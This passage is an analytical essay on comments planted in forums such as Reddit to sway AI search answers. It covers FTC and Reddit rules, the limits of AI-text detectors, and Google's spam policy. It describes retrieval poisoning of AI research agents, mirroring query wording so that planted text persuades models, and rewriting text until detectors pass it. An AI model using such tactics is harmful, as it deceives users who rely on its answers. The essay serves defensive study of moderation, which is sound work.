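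Some hidden connections are harmless. In a variation on that example, the dog owner gets a free trial bag through a store coupon, and the manufacturer doesn't ask for a review or give him reason to think it expects one. His post still isn't an endorsement, but it would be if he joined a programme whose members get free products in return for reviews.

Defining planted text by a connection to the *product* would miss some cases, though. In another example, an exterminator buys fake negative reviews of competitors. The reviewers have no connection to the businesses they criticize, but they hide that a rival paid them. The FTC doesn't class their posts as endorsements, but says they can still be deceptive.

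The posts by Londoners praising Angus Steakhouse are harder to classify as planted or honest. Gizmodo's *Redditors Are Trying to Poison Google's AI* traces the campaign to a complaint on r/London that influencers had ruined Black Pig, a sandwich stall in Borough Market, where the writer had found queues of more than 200 people. Commenters began steering visitors towards Angus Steakhouse, a chain that then had five branches in central London, and at least five more threads praised it over a few days in October 2024. *Angus Steakhouse controversy proves that we can't sleepwalk into a world* (Coffey, 2024) describes the chain as an overpriced tourist trap that no local would recommend sincerely.

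One commenter openly hoped that AI would learn from the thread and send tourists there. Other users reported a post as spam. A note evidently written by the subreddit's moderators continued the joke by claiming that they too wanted to keep this hidden gem a secret, but added that the post broke no rules and would stay. Neither Coffey nor Gizmodo reported an AI answer that repeated the praise.

Nobody paid these people and they had no connection to the restaurant, so the FTC's disclosure standard doesn't apply to them. The working definition is more useful here because it covers any interest that the reader isn't told about. The Londoners wanted shorter queues at the places they liked, and a tourist who took the posts at face value wouldn't know that. The posts were planted text for that tourist, but not for regulars on r/London, who understood the joke and weren't harmed by it.

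So whether an interest is hidden can depend on who is reading. It makes sense for a forum's moderators to judge a post by what the forum's readers will understand, and by that standard leaving the Angus threads up was reasonable. But an AI system may pass on the praise without the sarcasm. A research agent that reads only the search snippet may also miss an employee's honest disclosure if "I work there" is in a different sentence from the recommendation.

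The FTC has dealt with a similar problem in reposts. If a tennis player praises the clinic that fixed his eyesight, and the clinic reposts the praise without his disclosure of their relationship, the clinic has to disclose it because it is the seller. An AI company that drops a disclosure usually has no connection to the seller, so it is not obvious how the example applies to AI systems.

The working definition misses a comment by a waiter who recommends his restaurant on his day off because he loves the food, without mentioning his job or thinking of his employer's profits. Strictly, he didn't place the comment *to serve* an interest. But readers don't know about his tie to the restaurant, just as in the owner's case, and a test that depended on his private motive would be unworkable. A better definition counts a post as planted whenever its author has, or is acting for, an undisclosed interest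 that readers would want to know about. A post can meet this definition even if it is true and the interest isn't commercial.

### What Reddit and the FTC prohibit

Rule 2 of Reddit's sitewide content policy covers authentic content and manipulation, and Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report*, filed in California for the last quarter of 2023, summarizes it as a ban on content manipulation. In June 2026 Reddit described its sitewide rules more broadly in Mashable's *AI is fueling Reddit's spam problem*, saying they "strictly prohibit spam and inauthentic content". Its spam policies also forbid "repeated or unsolicited mass engagement", which could catch an honest fan who recommends the same headphones in forty threads.

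Tousseyn describes a breach of Rule 2 in which OtterlyAI created four subreddits and posted near-identical threads on the same 60 topics in each, 240 in all. It left one subreddit without any comments or votes. In another, every thread got 10 replies and 20 upvotes, and the other two were set up to receive 50 upvotes or 50 comments per thread. The company used bots to reach these numbers. Around June 22, 2026, Reddit's staff banned all four subreddits under Rule 2, including the one with no artificial engagement.

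From this description, Reddit seems to have needed only evidence of how the accounts behaved, not a false claim or an employee posing as a customer. That makes Rule 2 much easier to apply than the FTC's standard when somebody plants text on a large scale. It helps much less with the taco owner, who posts one comment from one account that looks like everyone else's.

The FTC's 2024 rule covers only some forum comments. It distinguishes a "consumer review", which appears on a site or page dedicated to reviews, from a "consumer testimonial", a promotional message that people are likely to take for a real customer's opinion or experience. When a consumer organization asked about Reddit during the drafting, the FTC replied that remarks on a site like Reddit, which isn't dedicated to reviews, are not consumer reviews but might be testimonials, "such as when an advertiser has paid for them". A forum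 comment by a customer who got no incentive and has no connection to the company is neither a review nor a testimonial under the rule.

The rule forbids a company to pay for reviews on condition that they are positive, but FTC staff confirm that this ban applies only to consumer reviews. A company therefore breaches the rule by buying five-star reviews on a retailer's page, but apparently not by buying equally positive Reddit comments, provided that the commenters really used the product and describe their experience truthfully. Hiding the payment could still violate the FTC Act's general ban on deceptive practices, which the Guides interpret.

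The rule's own disclosure duties apply only to insiders. Owners and managers must disclose their position when they write a testimonial. A business must also ensure disclosure when it spreads testimonials by its employees or agents, including staff of advertising and public relations firms. On a plain reading, the two FTC standards would treat Reddit comments as follows.

| Comment on Reddit | Endorsement Guides | 2024 rule |
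|---|---|---|
| An unpaid fan praises a product | Not an endorsement | Outside the rule |
| An owner poses as a customer | Owner must disclose | Likely breach |
| A waiter hides his job, on his own initiative | Waiter must disclose | Outside the rule unless the restaurant arranged it |
| An employee discloses the job clearly | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| A paid reviewer means it but hides the payment | Reviewer must disclose | No breach if the experience is real |
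| An agency invents a satisfied customer | Deceptive | Breach |
| A Londoner praises Angus Steakhouse as a joke | Not an endorsement | Outside the rule |

It is also unclear whether the rule covers bought upvotes. The rule bans buying fake "indicators of social media influence", including likes and comments generated by bots, when the buyer uses them to misrepresent their own influence or importance for a commercial purpose. An upvote makes a comment look popular, which isn't quite the same as making its author look influential.

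Knowingly breaking the rule can bring civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), a template dated December 22. The agency sent ten such letters that month, according to *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* (2026), a post on the law blog Inside Privacy. On May 11, 2026, the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which allegedly posed as a string of local repair companies while employing no technicians. The complaint alleges that the company's owners, employees and their relatives wrote five-star reviews, some with photographs of real people, and that the company bought more. The FTC says the fake reviews diluted genuine one-star reviews from customers.

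The case against TruHeight, which sold supplements supposed to make children taller, is closer to forum planting. Nelson Mullins' *Seeing Stars* reports that the FTC accused the company of fake reviews by employees and of inventing social media profiles to post praise on its own pages. The accounts of these cases don't mention comments planted in independent forums. The cases also concern businesses, since FTC staff say that ordinary consumers can't be liable under the rule for what they write. The law can punish a company long after its comments have reached an AI answer, but it doesn't specify which comments a moderator should delete when they are posted.

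### What a moderator can see

A moderator sees a username, the text and the public history of the account. For most of the criteria, that isn't enough.

| Criterion | What the post can show | What else a moderator would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is false | A factual error, if the moderator knows the subject | Whether the author really had the experience |
| Somebody paid the author | Usually nothing, unless the author mentions it | Payments, gifts or contracts |
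| The author hides a connection | At most a slip | The author's identity, employer and relatives |
| Several accounts are coordinated | Nothing in one post, but similar posts can raise suspicion | Who controls the accounts |
| A machine wrote it | Stock phrasing, which an honest person's chatbot also produces | How the author wrote it, and whether the experience is real |
| The author meant it to reach an AI system | Nothing, unless the author announces it, as on r/London | The author's purpose |

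The criterion that best defines planting is thus among the hardest to observe, and moderators have to infer it from other evidence. For example, someone on r/biohackers asked for advice about cholesterol in a thread titled "LDL Still High on Reta + low carb diet" and included a series of screenshots from an app that tracks peptide doses. ("Reta" is retatrutide, a weight-loss drug.) After people replied, the poster edited the post to add a link to the app, explaining, "since people keep asking this is the app I'm using".

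The moderator deleted the thread and asked the poster not to promote products they were affiliated with. The moderator told 404 Media that the makers of the app, PepPal Peptide Dose Tracker, were behind the thread and had used bots to post particular sequences of comments. Nobody has established who wrote the post.

If the moderator is right, the thread was planted from the start, even though it contained no link for most of the time it was up. Anyone checking it when it first went up would have seen a worried patient's post with some screenshots. If the moderator is wrong, a real patient edited the post as a courtesy, to answer a question other people had asked. The words would be the same in both cases, as with the two taco comments. The moderator was suspicious because the link appeared only after the discussion and the replies seemed automated. That is reasonable evidence, but an honest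 user with a popular thread could produce much of it by accident, and would lose a discussion about their own health if the thread were removed.

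## Why the wording does not separate planted from honest posts

People who write with a hidden interest, such as selling something, may still favor certain phrases, and a program trained on thousands of comments could detect a pattern too faint for a moderator to notice. The program would also be inexpensive to run and could check a comment before anyone read it.

### The Cornell detection test

Zhang and colleagues tried a simple version of this idea. They used three detectors to score 300 snippets of real user-generated text with a planted passage added at the end, and 300 clean snippets of matching length. Each detector measures how predictable a text is. Perplexity is low when a language model can easily predict each next word. Log-rank uses each word's position in the model's list of likely next words. Binoculars compares the text's predictability under two related models.

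Perplexity filters are a standard defense against poisoned documents. In earlier attacks on retrieval systems, a computer searched for strings of words that had the desired effect, and the result was usually garbled.

The team measured each detector by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen planted snippet a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Perplexity scored 0.675, Binoculars 0.650 and log-rank 0.615, so even the best detector ranked only about two in three pairs correctly.

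Those figures also come from treating smooth text as suspicious. The planted snippets were more fluent on average than the clean ones, so the standard filter, which flags odd text, would discard honest posts and keep planted ones. A filter that flags smooth text instead would also work poorly. If the perplexity scores follow bell curves with the averages and spreads in the paper, a threshold that flags the smoothest 5% of honest snippets would catch only about 3% of the planted ones. Honest writing varies more, so it includes more of both the smoothest and the oddest text.

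The test was fairly easy for planted text to pass. All three detectors were general-purpose and ran on versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019. GPT-4o-mini had written the planted passages, so the detectors were probably picking up machine fluency, and they would have even less to detect in a plug that an employee typed by hand.

A classifier trained on planted posts might do better, but Zhang and colleagues pointed out that no labeled collection of planted and honest posts existed to train one. Such a collection is hard to build because whoever labels the posts has to know each author's interests. The closest substitute is a set of comments from r/ChangeMyView, a debating subreddit where outside researchers secretly ran AI-generated accounts until a backlash stopped them. Reddit then let the moderators release the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) found in *How Far Did They Go?* that over two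 thirds of the comments adopted or targeted an identity and nearly all made some claim to authority. The comments are reliably labeled as planted because their origin is known. But they are arguments about opinions, not product recommendations, and they all come from one operation, so a classifier might learn that operation's habits by mistake.

Planted comments may repeat the wording of likely questions, but honest replies may too, so a filter that looks for this could flag both. Triedman, one of the Cornell researchers, told 404 Media that a snippet is especially convincing to a language model when it closely resembles the user's query. Someone planting a comment therefore has a reason to copy that wording. The Sol Azteca sentence begins "For the best Mexican food near Austin", and an honest reply to a thread with that title might begin the same way.

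### Can people or models spot a fake review?

Researchers know more about fake reviews than about planted posts, because they can generate the fake reviews themselves and so know which ones are fake. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 paper by Kovács among the earlier evidence that consumers struggle to recognize machine-written text. It also cites Kovács for the finding that detection software may fail when nobody knows which model wrote a review.

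One experiment used 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and 25 reviews written by ChatGPT o1. The prompt asked for a casual tone, uneven lengths and about five mistakes in every ten reviews. When 288 adults in the United Kingdom judged all 50 reviews, their accuracy was 50.8%, about what chance would give. They recognized 35.8% of the fakes but also called 34.2% of the real reviews fake.

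The more stars a real review gave, the more likely people were to call it fake, with a correlation of −0.72 between the rating and their accuracy. Meng and colleagues call this a scepticism bias towards praise that seems too good to be true. A moderator looking for planted recommendations reads mostly praise, so this bias would make them more likely to mistake honest fans' posts for planted ones.

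Seven leading language models did no better than the human participants, with accuracies between 35.6% and 50%. They erred in the other direction, calling most reviews real, and Grok-3 called all of them real. These models date from early 2025, and 50 reviews is a small set, so newer models might score higher. The study also can't show whether anyone can spot planting, because "real" meant only that a human had written the review, so a paid reviewer's post would have counted as real.

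In *CHASM*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that. They collected 4,992 posts from Rednote, a Chinese platform full of product recommendations, and had five students label the covert advertisements, which disguise a paid promotion as ordinary content. The students found 612. Another 1,127 posts were easy to confuse with the advertisements because they discussed products, though with no apparent motive to sell them.

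GPT-4o did best of the 15 models tested without special training. It found 84% of the covert advertisements, but fewer than half of the posts it flagged were advertisements, and its scores imply that it flagged about 13% of the posts that were not. Its most common error was to flag a post without enough evidence, sometimes when the post had nothing to do with a product. Training on the dataset helped a lot. After training, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, found 73% of the advertisements and wrongly flagged only about 3% of the other posts.

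This is far better than the Cornell result, but the labels explain much of the difference. The students could judge posts only by visible signs, such as purchase links, sales talk or a focus on one brand. They would have labelled a paid post without these signs as honest, and might have labelled an enthusiastic customer's post as an advertisement. Even with written guidelines, they initially agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65, on a scale where 1 is full agreement). The model learned to reproduce their judgments, and nobody checked how often they were right about who had been paid. The posts also gave the model much more information than a one-line Reddit recommendation would. They came with five images on average and with other users' comments, and the model did worse when the researchers removed either.

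### Short comments and AI-text detectors

Commercial AI text detectors often do not accept very short texts. GPTZero needs at least 250 characters, Copyleaks 350 characters and QuillBot 80 words, according to *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025). The Sol Azteca sentence has 79 characters, which is too short for all three.

The reason is mostly statistical. Many detectors score each word and average the scores, and an average of 15 words is much noisier than an average of 200. Janga and Zhan measured this effect in encyclopedia articles, news and Amazon reviews in *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026). They set each detector to flag about 5% of human texts at every length and counted how much machine text it caught. They measured length in tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. Thirteen English words usually make 15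 to 20 tokens.

| Length in tokens | Machine text caught by Binoculars | Machine text caught by a log-likelihood detector | Human text flagged by Binoculars with a threshold set for 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% | 3.7% | 29.4% |
| 20 | 13.0% | 5.1% | 24.0% |
| 50 | 21.6% | 9.7% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 29.3% | 20.8% | 19.1% |
| 200 | 59.1% | 36.3% | 6.8% |

Binoculars misses about seven in eight machine-written texts the length of the Cornell sentence. At that length, the log-likelihood detector, a close relative of the perplexity filter, does no better than flagging posts at random. Janga and Zhan estimate that it would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of machine text, which is longer than almost any restaurant recommendation.

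The last column shows what happens when somebody tunes a detector on long texts and then uses it on comments. If human texts have the same average score at every length, the false positive rate at length *n* is

false positive rate = 1 − Φ(z × √(n / n₀))

where n₀ is the length used for tuning, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the cut-off that gives the intended rate at n₀. For an intended rate of 1%, z is about 2.33. At a quarter of the original length the square root is one half, and the false positive rate rises to 12%. An honest person who writes briefly is then twelve times as likely to face a false accusation, though nothing on the moderator's screen has changed.

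Other tests mostly show that short texts are hard to classify. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), cutting documents to 50 words reduced the hit rate of the detector Fast-DetectGPT from 72% to 32%. Another detector, RADAR, appeared to improve only because it then flagged 61% of the *human* texts. The paper found that Binoculars was stable at all lengths. This contradicts Janga and Zhan's results, perhaps because the two teams used different texts and models. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) applied Fast-DetectGPT to 223,775 Reddit comments, and GPT-4o was the only language model whose comments the detector could reliably identify.

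In one impressive exception, *XDAC*, Go, Kim and colleagues trained a detector on 1.3 million human comments from Korean news sites and a million comments written by 14 language models. The human comments averaged 11 words. The detector scored 98.5% on F1, which combines the share of machine comments found with the share of flags that are correct. Human raters had judged 67% of the machine comments to be human, only slightly less than the 73% of real human comments they accepted. So machine and human comments can differ even when people can barely tell them apart.

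Some of the detector's clues were small formatting and typing habits. About a quarter of the human comments contained line breaks, double spaces or similar formatting, while machine comments almost never did. Humans also typed long strings of the Korean equivalent of "LOL". Anyone who knows about these habits can copy them. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), researchers trained language models on real tweets, and accuracy dropped by nearly 30 points even for a detector trained on the same kind of data.

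Even a perfect detector of machine writing could not reliably separate planted posts from honest ones. It would miss any planted post that a person wrote and flag any honest post that a machine wrote. If machines wrote half of the planted posts and a tenth of the honest ones, the detector would miss half of the planted posts and flag a tenth of the honest ones.

### A limit on every detector that reads only text

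It's possible to say something about all detectors at once, including ones that nobody has built yet. Let P(x) be the probability that a planted post consists of exactly the text x, and Q(x) the same probability for an honest post. The total variation distance between the two kinds of text is

d = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where the sum runs over all possible texts. The distance is 0 if planted and honest posts use every text equally often, and 1 if no text ever occurs in both groups. It also equals the largest gap that any set of texts can have between its share of planted posts and its share of honest ones.

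A detector that sees only the wording divides all possible texts into those it flags and those it leaves alone. Its hit rate is the share of planted posts in the flagged set, and its false positive rate is the share of honest posts in that set. No set has a gap larger than d, so

hit rate − false positive rate ≤ d

The same holds for a human moderator who judges by the text alone. Adding randomness to the decisions doesn't help, because it only averages over several flagged sets.

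Suppose the distance is 0.2. A detector that catches 30% of planted posts must then flag at least 10% of honest ones. If a forum gets 10,000 comments, of which 200 are planted, the best possible outcome at that hit rate looks like this:

| | Posted | Removed | Left up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| Honest | 9,800 | 980 | 8,820 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,040 | 8,960 |

Only about one removal in 17 is correct. The detector wrongly removes 980 honest posts, while the planted share of the posts left up falls from 2% to 1.6%. It flags planted posts at three times the rate of honest ones, but there are 49 honest posts for every planted one, so flagging even a tenth of the honest posts produces far more wrong removals than correct ones.

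Nobody has measured the distance for a real forum, so 0.2 is an illustration, but it is close to the minimum distance implied by the Cornell test. The bound limits the hit rate at every false positive rate, and adding up those limits shows that the AUROC can't exceed ½ + d − d²/2, where d is the distance. For a distance of 0.2, that is 0.68, just above the best score in the Cornell test. The snippets in that test must therefore have been at least about 0.19 apart, and could have been further apart if the detectors missed something.

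At a distance of 0.2, the bound still allows a detector to catch 20% of planted posts without flagging any honest ones, provided that a fifth of planted posts use wording that no honest person would. Examples include pasted press releases and comments that still contain the instructions given to the chatbot. Removing these is easy and worthwhile. Beyond that 20%, each additional percentage point of planted posts caught means flagging at least one more percentage point of honest posts.

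A larger gap between planted and honest posts helps, but the small number of planted posts remains a problem. If the trained model in the Rednote study had the same error rates on this forum, it would flag about 146 of the 200 planted comments and about 270 honest ones. That might be accurate enough to pick posts for closer review, but not to remove them automatically.

A forum could have people check every flag. At a minute each, the 1,040 comments in the table would take about 17 hours. But the bound also applies to people who read only the same text, and the participants in Meng and colleagues' study fell far short of it. Checking is useful when the moderator can look at something else, such as the account's history.

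### What wrong removals cost

In 2023, Stack Exchange, which runs Stack Overflow and other question-and-answer sites, told its volunteer moderators to stop removing most posts just because they suspected AI had written them. The company believed moderators were punishing too many innocent people. Many moderators went on strike because they expected the new policy to fill the sites with bad machine-written answers.

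For *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed 15 Reddit moderators from communities that restrict AI writing. Twelve looked for telltale phrases or forms in the text, and six considered the account's past behavior. Six had pasted posts into detection tools, though moderators generally knew the tools were unreliable. A moderator of r/WritingPrompts said one tool was so bad with short pieces that "every poem got flagged as AI".

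Some of the posts described in the interviews were planted. A moderator of r/CryptoCurrency described companies using AI to write coin "research" that looked like the work of an ordinary user. But most of the interviews concern undisclosed AI writing of any kind, and several moderators saw good reasons for it. A moderator of r/AskHistorians gave the example of an expert on German history who writes an answer in German and has ChatGPT translate it.

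The moderators took accusations seriously. One from r/explainlikeimfive said they might watch an account for a while before banning anyone, and one from r/changemyview said they always try to talk to the user. Both steps take time, and a chatbot can produce a long post much faster than a volunteer can read it.

Most of the 15 moderators were confident that their methods worked, but it is hard to see how they could know. A planted post that gets through looks like every other post, and an innocent person whose comment disappears may just leave. A moderator of r/news admitted this problem in the remark that gave the paper its title. Lloyd and colleagues also worry that the methods are biased against newcomers and people writing in a second language, and that most of the moderators seemed unaware of this. The interviews date from ChatGPT's first year, so the telltale phrases are probably out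 of date, but moderators still lack feedback on whether their decisions were right.

Moderators also disagree with each other. *The Gray Area* (2026) analyzed 4.3 million entries from five years of moderation logs in 24 subreddits and found that moderators disputed one case in seven, often when the user's intent was in question. Judging whether a post was planted depends largely on working out what its author is hiding, so moderators probably dispute these cases more often than most.

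Reports from ordinary users, which many moderators rely on, are not a good way to identify planted posts either. *That's AI Slop, You Bot!* (2026) examined 25 million comments on Reddit and the technology forum Hacker News. The features that statistically distinguish AI text from human text did not predict which human comments users accused of being AI. Insults such as "AI slop" made up a rapidly growing share of accusations, but older words for planting, such as "shill" and "astroturf", showed no such rise. People seem to use the accusation to police who belongs, so a moderator who acts on it is enforcing the accusers' dislikes.

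Some honest users are more likely than others to have their posts mistaken for AI writing. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* describes Campbell, a deaf woman who struggled to communicate as a child and came to depend on writing. She now writes in subreddits about consciousness and Jungian psychology, where other users keep telling her that her posts are not her own. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), an old OpenAI detector flagged 1.9% of Reddit posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by other users. The gap is small, and some of the flagged posts may really have been machine-written, but the difference would add up for someone who posts every day.

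Even a low error rate adds up for people who post often. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of honest comments at random, a person who posts 20 honest comments has an 88% chance of losing at least one. At 1%, the chance is still 18%. But real detectors react to writing style, so their errors aren't random. The same few people would lose comment after comment while most users never noticed a problem.

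Honest users may also change how they write. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that a detector can lead people to use language models more and to produce worse text than they would without it. For example, someone who wrote every word of a post herself might run it through a chatbot to remove anything that looks like a chatbot's style. The paper proves that such effects are possible but does not measure how common they are on Reddit.

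Removing honest comments by mistake can also make AI answers worse. Suppose a thread about tacos has five honest recommendations and one planted one, and the forum uses the detector from the example above, which catches 30% of planted comments and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. The detector has a 30% chance of removing the planted comment and a 41% chance of removing at least one honest comment. When it removes only honest comments, the planted one makes up a larger share of the recommendations left for readers and for any AI system that retrieves the thread.

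### Would better detectors solve the problem?

Detectors will improve. Few of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, and the Korean results show how much a detector can gain from a million examples of the right kind. Better detectors could recognize machine writing in shorter comments and make fewer mistakes about people with unusual styles. Fitting a detector to one forum would also help. In Janga and Zhan's tests, a single threshold for 50-token texts wrongly flagged 13% of Wikipedia passages but under 1% of news passages, so a threshold that suits r/AskHistorians could work badly on r/austinfood.

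Janga and Zhan propose withholding the verdict at text lengths where the detector catches too little machine text to be useful. When they required it to catch at least 30%, it gave no verdict on any text of 100 tokens or fewer. This rule sensibly protects honest users, but it exempts nearly all the comments that a 13-word plug would blend in with.

Watermarks, which are statistical patterns that a language model can build into its output, are also hard to detect in short posts. A watermark would identify only the model that wrote a post, not whether the post was planted. A marketer could also avoid watermarks by using a model that doesn't add them or by writing the post without a model.

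The best language models might be able to check a comment's facts as well as its style, but this would help mainly when the product is invented. A model with a search engine could find out that Sol Azteca doesn't exist and flag the comment. Such checks would have defeated much of the Cornell simulation, which promoted invented products. But most businesses that pay for planted comments are real, with real addresses and some satisfied customers, so a check would confirm what the comment says.

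Even an improved detector cannot tell a diner's comment from a restaurant owner's by wording if the two comments are identical. People who plant posts can also make their wording more like that of honest posts, which reduces the difference that every detector relies on. They can run a draft through a public detector and rewrite it until it passes, or pay a real customer to describe a real meal.

The bound loosens when the detector gets more information. If it also has data on which other products an account has praised, and when, it can compare whole histories instead of sentences, and two people who wrote the same sentence may have very different histories.

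## Can a comment be removed because of its effect on a model?

If a planted comment can be worded exactly like an honest one, a forum might judge comments by their effect on AI answers instead of by who wrote them. Tingwei Zhang, one of the Cornell researchers, doubted that this could work. Zhang told 404 Media that real diners also post about good restaurants, and that a moderator can't really tell them, "You cannot post this comment because it'll poison an LLM."

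Zhang said this in an interview but did not explain the reasoning. The four premises below are a reconstruction, and Zhang might not accept all of them.

1. A rule for removing comments must turn on something a moderator can establish.
2. A comment's effect on AI answers depends on the question, the search ranking and the model, and it changes when they do.
3. Honest recommendations have the same effect, which is why they are worth retrieving.
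4. A rule that removes honest recommendations defeats the purpose of an advice forum.

If all four premises hold, a comment's effect on a model can't by itself justify removing it. But each premise is open to objection, and some need to be revised.

### Measuring the effect of one comment

A platform could measure the effect. It could put a set of questions to an AI system with the comment in the thread, do the same without it, and compare the answers. If w(q) is the share of users who ask question q, the comment's effect on how often the system names a product is

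effect = Σ w(q) × [P(mention | q, with comment) − P(mention | q, without comment)]

The effect is easy to detect for an invented restaurant, because the agent would never name it without the comment. One appearance is therefore enough, and at Co-STORM's overall mention rate of about 31%, ten runs would have a 97% chance of producing at least one. Detecting the effect is much harder for a real restaurant, which the agent might name anyway. Suppose the agent names it in 40% of reports without the comment and 50% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a moderator would need about 390 runs with the comment and 390 without it, and that would test only one comment on one AI system.

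Comparing whole reports doesn't make a planted comment's effect easy to detect. Zhang and colleagues scored how similar each successfully altered report was to a clean report on the same question, with 1 as the closest possible match. Co-STORM's pairs averaged 0.86, while pairs of clean reports on different questions about the same topic averaged 0.72. The planted name had changed little else in the reports. Two clean reports on the same question would have been a better baseline, because they would show how much reports vary when nobody has planted anything.

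A large platform could afford all these runs, but the results could soon be out of date. Search engines take time to index new comments and may later drop old ones. Zhang and colleagues did not test how their results would change over time. When ChatGPT's citations of Reddit fell in August 2026, many comments probably lost influence on its answers even though their wording had not changed. Moderation also changes the effects. If moderators delete four of five taco recommendations, the fifth has less competition and may start to break a rule based on effect.

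Premise 1 is more convincing if it requires a rule to depend on something that the author can know and the moderator can find evidence about. Without that qualification, it might seem to rule out removing planted posts too, because a moderator can't see the hidden interest that makes a post planted. The taco owner already owned his restaurant when he posted, and evidence of that can turn up later. He also knows he owns it, so he can obey a rule that tells him to disclose it. A diner can't know what ChatGPT will do with a comment next month.

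It also applies only to removal. Reddit distinguishes in its content policy between the explicit rules that moderators enforce and the implicit influence of votes. Anyone can downvote a comment without proving anything about it.

The AI company also shares responsibility for a comment's effect. Zhang told 404 Media that language models give a random Reddit comment almost the same weight as an article on a government website, and thought the problem was more for AI companies to solve. If a company changed that weighting, a comment that had broken a rule against affecting a model's answers could become harmless without its author changing anything.

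Above all, the test measures influence, not dishonesty. If the diner and the restaurant owner post the same sentence in the same place, the test gives the same result for both. It uses only the text and the surrounding thread, so it has the same limit as other detectors that do.

### Do planted comments have a larger effect?

Premise 3 would be doubtful if planted comments changed AI answers far more than honest ones did. There is some reason to expect a difference, since someone planting a comment can pick a thread that AI systems often retrieve and copy the wording of likely questions. Zhang and colleagues also had a language model make their planted passages attractive to AI systems. They cite research by Aggarwal and others which found that authoritative language, quotations and statistics can affect whether a source appears in an AI answer.

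The Cornell results can't show how large the difference is, because the main experiments did not include honest comments of the same length in the same positions. One of the team's examples suggests the difference may be small. In a clean run, Co-STORM's report cited r/austinfood and described the real restaurant El Naranjo as "highly recommended", the same words used for Sol Azteca in the altered run. The altered report also cited the thread for two real restaurants, Casa Garcia's and Cazuela's. This is a single example, and nobody has checked who wrote the posts about the real restaurants.

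Some planted claims have a startling effect on AI answers. Gizmodo's *Google's Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI* mentions a BBC journalist who got ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search tools to say that he had won the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship. This probably worked because hardly any other page dealt with the subject. If so, a genuine winner of an equally obscure contest could have had the same effect by posting the truth.

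A direct test would remove one comment at a time from real threads and measure how much each removal changed the model's answers. Researchers could then compare the effects of planted and honest comments of similar length, position and subject.

Even if planted comments were clearly more likely than honest ones to have a large effect on a model, that might not help a moderator much. If one comment in 50 is planted and a moderator removes every comment with a large effect, at least half of the removed comments will be planted only if large effects are at least 49 times as common among planted comments as among honest ones. Copying the wording of popular questions is unlikely to produce that large a difference.

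Campaigns are different because they can increase a comment's effect with extra accounts and bought votes. But a moderator can look for those directly, without measuring the effect.

### Forums that accept the loss

Some forums accept losing honest posts. In 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said, as quoted by 404 Media, that companies' answer engine optimization, along with a surge in AI use and in interest in peptides, had "put serious pressure on content quality". Members can still discuss these subjects in weekly megathreads (single threads for everyone's comments on a subject), according to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search*.

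This is an exception to premise 4. An honest person with a question about peptides can no longer start a thread, and the moderators decided that the loss was worth it. A photography forum could ban restaurant tips and lose almost nothing. The premise is true of a forum such as r/austinfood, which would have little left without restaurant recommendations, but not of every forum or subject.

An effect on AI answers can be a good reason to adopt a rule but a bad test for applying it. The r/biohackers moderators adopted their ban partly because companies were trying to influence AI answers, but they can apply it by checking a post's subject rather than its effect, and members can know in advance whether a post will break it. Similarly, governments set speed limits because fast driving causes crashes, but police enforce them by measuring a car's speed, without estimating how many crashes the driver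 would have caused.

### Google's rule on manipulating AI answers

Google's search spam policy is the best counterexample to the argument. Since May 15, 2026, its examples of spam have included "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search." Schwartz, in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*, printed the old and new versions of the sentence. The old one mentioned only deceiving users and getting content ranked highly.

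Google therefore treats an attempt to influence a language model as grounds for a penalty throughout its search engine. This is strong evidence that a workable rule can refer to AI answers. Google's *Latest documentation updates* calls the change a clarification. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* reports that the spam update Google began rolling out in June enforces this policy along with the others.

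But Google's rule concerns attempts to change an AI answer, whether or not they succeed, so it doesn't cover a comment that changes an answer unintentionally. The cases below show the difference between intent and effect.

| Comment | Did the author try to influence AI? | Did an AI answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| The joke about glue on pizza | No | Yes |
| A diner's taco review that ChatGPT happens to repeat | No | Yes |
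| A Londoner's praise of Angus Steakhouse, posted in the hope that AI would learn it | Yes | Not as far as anyone has reported |
| A paid comment that no AI system retrieves | Yes | No |
| A bakery fan's honest review, written in the hope that ChatGPT will repeat it, which it does | Yes | Yes |

A rule based on effect would remove the taco review and leave the paid comment up. Google's wording would do the opposite. The bakery review is less clear. Its author did try to influence an AI answer, but Google doesn't define "manipulate", so her attempt may or may not count.

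The word must mean more than wanting to appear in an AI answer, because on the same day Google published a guide to doing just that. In the guide, Google recommends first-hand reviews as content that may help a site appear in AI answers. It also warns that making a separate page for every possible wording of a question breaks the spam policy if the main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI responses. So the bakery fan doesn't seem to be breaking the policy.

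The guide's wording on planted recommendations is milder. It lists seeking inauthentic mentions, in forum discussions and elsewhere, among the things that site owners can ignore, because it "isn't as helpful as it might seem". PPC Land (2026) lists inauthentic mentions among the practices that the spam policy covers, but the phrase comes from the guide. Buying forum comments could still break the policy's general ban on manipulation. But as Search Engine Journal points out, nobody outside Google knows where the company draws the line between earning a mention and engineering one.

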